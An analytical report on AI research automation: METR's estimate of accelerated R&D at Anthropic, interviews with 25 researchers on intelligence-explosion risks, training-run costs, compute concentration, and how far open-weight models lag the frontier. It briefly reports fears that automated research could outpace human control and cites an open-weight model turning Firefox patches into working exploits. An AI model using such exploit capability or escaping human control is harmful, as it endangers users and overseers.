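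METR's estimate that the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate covers every cause of the acceleration. If AI accounts for more than half of the additional 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace could therefore still have been true in October on the central estimate, though the interval is wide enough to include a doubling. The result also does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but self-sustaining acceleration would require the index to keep accelerating with training compute and other outside inputs held constant.

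Other researchers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to tell by how much, and argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, the need to know how to organise automated research is a barrier to entry, and competition gives companies that have this knowledge a reason to keep it secret.

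### What 25 researchers expected

Researchers had predicted some of this secrecy a year earlier. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, a training programme in AI alignment. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from industry and nonprofits. Many were selected because they had worked on or thought about self-improvement, so the proportions can't be taken as representative of AI researchers in general, and Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus.

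In the study's headline result, 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the study's own chart of individual views but counts only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The number evidently depends on how long spoken answers are sorted into categories, which Field and colleagues had an AI model do for the charts. In 18 interviews, participants worried that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 that it would outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Six raised the concern that power would concentrate in whichever company or country automated AI research first.

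Employees of frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Sceptical participants pointed out that the companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Frontier researchers replied that they had seen earlier objections proved wrong firsthand. Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. That expectation is consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit.

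The interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments. According to the paper's abstract, a larger share, 17 of 25, expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

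Twelve participants argued that releasing a model would help competitors. Ten pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. One former frontier researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case the company would gain more from using the model than from renting it out. But ten participants thought that companies need revenue and investment too badly to withhold their best products. A startup founder estimated that a laboratory must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing sales. Competition could therefore push a company to release its best model or to withhold it, depending on whether it needs money or lead time more.

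In 2025, a professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in an intelligence explosion. This is one person's impression, and weak evidence about what those companies are building now.

### Who has such systems now

At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, run research programmes in which agents do a large share of the work. Neither claims to have an AI that builds its successor alone, and McCandlish summarises METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anyone can buy access to both companies' coding agents, but that access doesn't include the experiment compute, the internal data, or the newest models.

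That last difference is already visible at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the recent acceleration were unreleased, and that the company had finished training three of them between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

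Companies have long held models back before release. Field and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. But the models being held back now can help build the next ones, and faster progress means the same delay leaves everyone outside the company further behind. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a six-month wait puts an outside developer behind by more than 11 months of progress at the old pace.

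## What training a frontier model costs and who can pay

An outside developer can avoid that wait only by training its own frontier model. Published costs for a training run range from a few hundred thousand dollars to hundreds of millions, partly because the models differ in size and partly because the figures include different expenses.

### Three ways to price a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, used three methods. The first, amortised cost, charges a run only for the value its hardware loses while the run is using it, plus electricity. Chips lose value because better ones keep arriving, and the researchers assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Their formula for the hardware is approximately

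cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the rate at which value falls. Suppose that a chip, with its share of the server and the networking, is worth $30,000 when training begins. Each hour of use then costs about $1.10, and a run of 10 million chip-hours costs about $11 million.

The second method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. It is simpler, but its results are about twice as high on average, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. The third method estimates the full cost of developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay.

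A newcomer that wants to own its hardware must pay much more than the amortised cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 had an amortised cost of $40 million, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. A newcomer can avoid that purchase by renting, if a cloud company has enough chips free in one place.

### Whether the billion-dollar forecast came true

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). They used 41 models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released. Estimates based on rental prices showed almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year. Extending the trend from GPT-4, they forecast a training run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

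Epoch's later data support estimates both below and above the old trend of 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database up to July 2026 to track the most expensive training run with a public estimate, and finds that its cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, that is about $400 million, compared with about $740 million had the old trend continued. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. The higher rate fits Epoch's other figures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023, so costs should rise about 3.4 times a year.

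Missing data is the most likely reason for the conflict. Poleg's chart can include only models whose cost someone has been able to estimate, and one undisclosed run would change it. Individual models also depart from the trend. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to be another exception. No public estimate confirms an amortised cost of $1 billion, but a run with an amortised cost of $400 million would cost about $800 million at rental prices.

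### One run, worked through

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). To price a run of that size by the rental method, we can assume that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, achieves 40% of that speed, and rents for $2 an hour.

- Useful speed per chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second
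- Chip time: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 347 million hours
- Cost: 347 million × $2 = about $0.7 billion

Finishing in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, on the site techyes.pages.dev, cites an Epoch estimate of about $490 million for the real run. The site is a weak source, but the gap is in the expected direction if Epoch used amortised cost.

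Only the chip's top speed is a published specification. The size of the run is an estimate, and the utilisation (the 40%) and the rent are assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula for Chinese developers with a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 and a utilisation of 15% to 35%. They assume a lower utilisation because the chip in their calculation, Nvidia's H800, moves data more slowly than the H100. With their values, the same run costs between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion.

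The cost also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Much of the time is spent generating attempts, and utilisation is lower. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total cost would rise from $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost, because the same chip does more operations per second.

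### Experiments, staff and data

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Cost of final runs |
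|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

OpenAI spent the rest of its research compute on experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models it never released. If a $0.7 billion training run used a tenth of its developer's research compute, as at OpenAI, the developer's total research compute would cost $7 billion.

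The OpenAI row is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which made the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models involved, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values, such as 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $400 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion.

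Cottier and colleagues had assumed much less experimentation. Their third method puts a model's total compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. The two estimates cover different things, since a company's yearly research bill also includes basic research and abandoned projects that nobody would assign to one model. The yearly bill is the better guide for a newcomer, which can't know in advance which projects it will abandon. But a newcomer may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share on final runs is consistent with that, but Z.ai's share isn't. Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question.

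At the research level of self-modification, agents that run more experiments add to the largest cost. They could reduce it by choosing experiments better, but Anthropic and OpenAI still leave those choices largely to people.

Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B to research staff, including their shares in the company. Hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy only 2% to 6%. The number of named contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. Hardware costs over each model's full development grew even faster, from $4 million to $90 million. These totals exclude training data purchases and data-centre buildings, so they understate what an entrant needs to spend.

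### What DeepSeek's figures include

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known claim of cheap training. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers the final run, including a short stage of further training at the end. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data, and the total also omits salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. In 2025 DeepSeek gave a smaller figure, $294,000, for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. That sum covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1, so anyone starting from nothing would first have to pay to train a model like V3.

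The figures can be fairly compared with those for other final runs. The worked example assumes the same rent of $2 per chip-hour, and it costs 124 times as much as V3 because it uses 124 times as many chip-hours. The gap between $5.6 million and $0.7 billion therefore exists because DeepSeek's run was much smaller, not because its figure omits some items. The omissions do hide the cost of getting to the point where such a run works. As an illustration, if final runs made up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, which is still far below OpenAI's budget. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability also keeps falling, which helps developers that are content to match what others have already achieved.

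### Who has the money

Staying at the frontier takes more chips every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17 times in the two years to the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Building one takes about two years, so even a newcomer that can afford it has to rent capacity or wait.

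The companies that own most of this capacity are spending amounts that few others could match. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. In June, Epoch found that by the third quarter, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. They would then have to cover the difference from savings or by borrowing.

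Much less was public about OpenAI and Anthropic until this year, and the figures still vary in quality. US rules require the annual accounts in a share prospectus to be audited, but not the figures for part of a year.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited accounts, leaked to the press |
| OpenAI, costs in 2025 | $34 billion | Audited accounts, leaked to the press |
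| OpenAI, compute in 2026 | about $50 billion | Spending commitment |
| Anthropic, revenue in first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus, part-year |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure in first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Prospectus, part-year |
| Anthropic, revenue in first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | Updated prospectus, part-year |
| Both companies, annualised revenue in August 2026 | $105 billion | Epoch estimate, unaudited |

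*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, relays the OpenAI accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft. Annualised revenue, the measure in Epoch AI's estimate, projects recent sales over a full year, so it overstates what a company has earned if growth stops.

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly revenue can catch up with the cost of compute. In the first half of 2025, it spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $1.16 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A year later, that spending equaled 55% of revenue. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash loss from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. The operating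 loss was $693 million. Compute spending has kept rising. Epoch puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Investors have supplied far more money than customers have. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026), an aggregator of AI news. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's proceeds would pay for the training run in the worked example more than a hundred times, but for only two one-gigawatt data centres.

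Anthropic has already promised much of its money to suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calls the company's commitments "a $441 billion asterisk" on its finances, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) counts roughly $800 billion for compute alone. The two figures evidently cover different contracts, but either is many times Anthropic's current yearly revenue.

The prospectus also suggests why a company would take on such obligations. In thezvi's reading, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The warning may be exaggerated, since prospectuses have to cover everything that might go wrong. Still, Anthropic gives competition as a reason to automate research in a document for which it is legally liable.

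### Whether high costs keep new companies out

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra give the economic argument for concentration in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Developing a model is a high fixed cost, and serving one more user costs little by comparison, so the cost per user falls as a developer grows. With the research bill of $7 billion a year given above, a developer with sales of $70 billion spends 10% of its revenue on research, while one with sales of $10 billion has to spend 70% for an equally good model. The larger company can cut its prices, or spend more on research, until the smaller one falls behind. A company can also benefit from economies of scope by selling one base model for many uses, such as writing software, answering customers and summarising contracts, which spreads the cost further.

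Korinek and Vipra nonetheless described competition among the leading developers as fierce, though they thought the tendency toward concentration might prevail later. They were also concerned about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. Anthropic, for example, buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models and compete with it. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic.

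However, a fixed cost excludes only developers who can't raise the money. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues' summary of their paper, names investment as a possible bottleneck, since developers would struggle to raise capital unless investors believed in the returns. Investors have believed in them so far, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows. When Anthropic announced a building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion.

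Most of that debt depends on a guarantor. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. Part of that 2.75-point gap compensates the unguaranteed lenders for being repaid last, so the gap is an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth. On $24 billion, that limit is $660 million a year, nearly the price of the training run in the worked example. Google gave similar support to $15.2 billion of separate loans for data centres.

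This is good evidence that a leading developer can borrow ahead of its revenue, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer can, since a newcomer has no sales record and may find no supplier willing to back it. Anthropic also entered the market when doing so was cheaper. A company trying to repeat its rise would face a rival that spends more on compute every four days than Anthropic spent in all of 2023.

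Investors still finance new companies that aim at self-improving AI. Former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to have AI design the chips that better AI will run on. In January 2026 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. That would pay for more than 13,000 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine at $22,000 each, but for less than half of the training run in the worked example. A start-up of this size can work on one part of the self-improvement loop, such as chip design, or build agents on someone else's base model. It would have to raise perhaps twenty times as much every year to run a frontier research programme.

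Computing capacity is less concentrated than frontier development. Epoch AI judged in May that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a newcomer with enough money could in principle outbid other users for it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, already rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting avoids the two-year wait, though both of these companies are already at the frontier.

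### How many developers are at the frontier

A fixed amount of training compute is a poor test of who is at the frontier, because more developers pass it every year. Epoch AI projected in June 2025 that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A better test is whether an organisation could repeat the largest publicly known training run, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the worked example, within a month on the computing power it already has. Based on Epoch's estimates for December 2025, five organisations could.

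| Developer | Capacity, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Days of the whole fleet for the worked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 15 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 24 |

No company would stop serving customers to train a model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so the run would have taken about 17 days on the research half. The same run would have used more than three years of Z.ai's disclosed research compute budget and nearly five years of MiniMax's, though both companies have raised money since.

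The count of five is a minimum because Epoch made estimates for only these five developers. Large Chinese technology companies are the most likely to join them. They could pay for training with money from their other businesses, but China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

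## How fast frontier capability reaches developers with less money

A developer that can't afford a frontier training run can download a model that a richer company has published, or wait until training an equally good one becomes cheap enough. On most measures, the best downloadable model is about four to seven months behind the frontier. Waiting for training costs to fall takes years, and estimates of how many differ widely.

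### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points.

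Counting only statistically significant differences in score shortens the measured lag. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. Requiring a higher score would raise the average lag to six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5), so on the stricter test it was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range on each of these scores is more than ten points wide, so a model can easily count as level with one that scores a few points higher.

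The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In 2025 it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

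The improvement may not last. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps it saw from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber skills. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

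### What benchmark scores can hide

Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A plausible reason is that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the capability gap is, because that depends on what the leaders released in the meantime. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

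Sources disagree most sharply about Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 appeared ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

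But Amodei's estimate was about cyber capabilities, and K3's results in that area were much weaker. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The result is consistent with Amodei's estimate, though it can't be converted into a lag in months.

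Building a self-modifying agent depends more on programming than on breaking into browsers, and the newest open-weight models look stronger at programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They contrast this with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, which in their view nobody used for economically valuable work.

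### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls because chips improve and algorithms need less computing. For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

A common estimate is that the algorithmic efficiency of language models roughly triples each year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a factor of 2.8, which halves the compute needed for the same performance every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds faster gains, though broadly consistent with earlier work. Other estimates are about a factor of 6 a year, and the highest are factors of 16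 to 60.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different models. Epoch AI's table of index scores lists estimated training compute for some models, and two pairs of these models give very different rates.

- **GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.** GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 21 months later. The compute fell by a factor of 6.4, or 2.8 times a year. The true gain was larger, because V3 also scored higher.
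- **Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5.** Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than seven months later. The compute fell by a factor of 86, which would be more than 3,000 times a year if it continued.

There is no evidence that algorithms improve 3,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so a later developer could save a lot by avoiding its waste. Later developers can also reuse published ideas, train on a stronger model's answers and tune their models to the benchmarks. Estimates based on the cheapest model to match an old benchmark score include all of these effects, while estimates based on how well models predict ordinary text leave most of them out. The first kind gives higher figures and is closer to what a later developer experiences, except for the gains from tuning to benchmarks.

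The estimated delay varies by years depending on the assumed rate at which costs fall. If a capability costs $500 million to train today and a developer has $1 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 500. That takes ln 500 ÷ ln g years if the cost falls by a factor of g each year. The last column of the table assumes that chips also give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use.

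| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years until the run costs $1 million | With cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |

These are prices for the final run alone, and they assume that the developer knows the better algorithms, which leading companies increasingly keep secret.

### Whether the gap closes

Pilz and colleagues separate two results of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance, for rich and poor developers alike. In the example above, by the time $1 million buys today's $500 million capability, a company still spending $500 million gets the equivalent of 500 times the computing it gets today, so it remains ahead of the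 small developer.

Large developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first. Pilz and colleagues expect them to lose that lead only where performance has an upper limit. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them now gains almost nothing.

Gundlach and colleagues think that something like a ceiling applies much more widely. Their measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They use a published formula,

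loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective training compute in FLOP, including algorithmic gains, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing removes. One developer spends $1,000 on every model. The other starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms. Their formula gives the following gaps.

| Year | Leader's spending on a run | Gap in loss |
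|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.17 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. It shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor and the leader has less left to gain.

A small gap in loss may still matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a tiny advantage can decide who wins in direct competition, and that their argument is uncertain for models that learn by trial and error instead of by imitating human text. In their data, the gap with the best model on a knowledge test narrowed sharply among models in a fixed price range. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have stayed constant or grown.

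*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, explains how both patterns can occur together. In the paper's terms, a performance measure is "meek" if the gap between a developer whose effective compute grows quickly and one whose effective compute grows more slowly eventually goes to zero. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, including any test scored out of 100. With no upper limit, the gap usually persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

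The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a cheap model makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 and an expensive one on 1 in 1,000. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time. If both become ten times as reliable, their success rates rise to 99.0% and 99.9%, and the gap falls from about nine points to one. But the gap between the longest tasks they can finish half the time grows tenfold, because the cheap model goes from 69 steps to 693 and the expensive one from 693 to about 6,930.

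For self-modifying agents, the choice of measure depends on the job. Writing a better file-editing tool is a short task with a clear standard, and a cheap model will eventually do it about as well as an expensive one. Running a research programme for weeks without help depends on how long a task the model can complete, so the richer developer's advantage there could last. Some dangerous capabilities are more like the file-editing tool, in that an attacker doesn't need the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which was not the best model available, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

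The 2026 data support the access and performance effects more clearly than they support convergence. DeepSeek's estimated training compute grew only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, but its index score rose from 133 to 146. Over the same period, the leading closed score in Epoch's table rose from 143 to 153. The gap therefore narrowed from 10 points to 7, partly because DeepSeek had adopted step-by-step reasoning, a one-time gain.

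Across all open-weight developers, the average gap on Epoch's index was about 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. Fogelson and colleagues describe such an index as roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute. If so, a developer with a fixed budget should fall steadily further behind. The best open-weight developers haven't done so, probably because their budgets aren't fixed. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, used about three times as much compute as V3. So the lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how a developer with a fixed budget would do if it had to train its own model.

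### Distillation

One shortcut is what AI companies call distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers often include step-by-step reasoning, which is expensive to obtain in any other way.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho asks whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. If it cut the need by a factor of four, for instance, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need 2.5 times as much as it had.

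His best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, whose answers served to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's skill at mathematics but lost more than half of its score in science. Distillation is therefore a cheap way to copy a narrow skill, but it copies general ability less reliably. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 looked strong on common benchmarks but much weaker on browser exploits. The Decoder also raises distillation as a possible explanation.

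Distillation requires a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation mostly helps a developer follow others, because the teacher model has to exist before the student's training can begin. If that training takes three months, a developer that starts on the day a new model appears will finish at least three months behind. Ho also expects developers to need their own large-scale trial-and-error training for strong reasoning, and this training requires computing power and many practice tasks. Copying published or rumoured methods has similar limits. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, but leading companies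 can copy methods from smaller rivals just as easily.

### What developers keep back

A student model needs access to its teacher model, so a company can slow its followers by withholding its best model or selling it only to chosen customers. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were also unreleased.

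The published lag is also too short because companies withhold models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open-weight model that seems four months behind is really seven. During those three months, the company can use the model for research, which Ho thinks could widen the capability gap within a few years even if the computing gap stays the same.

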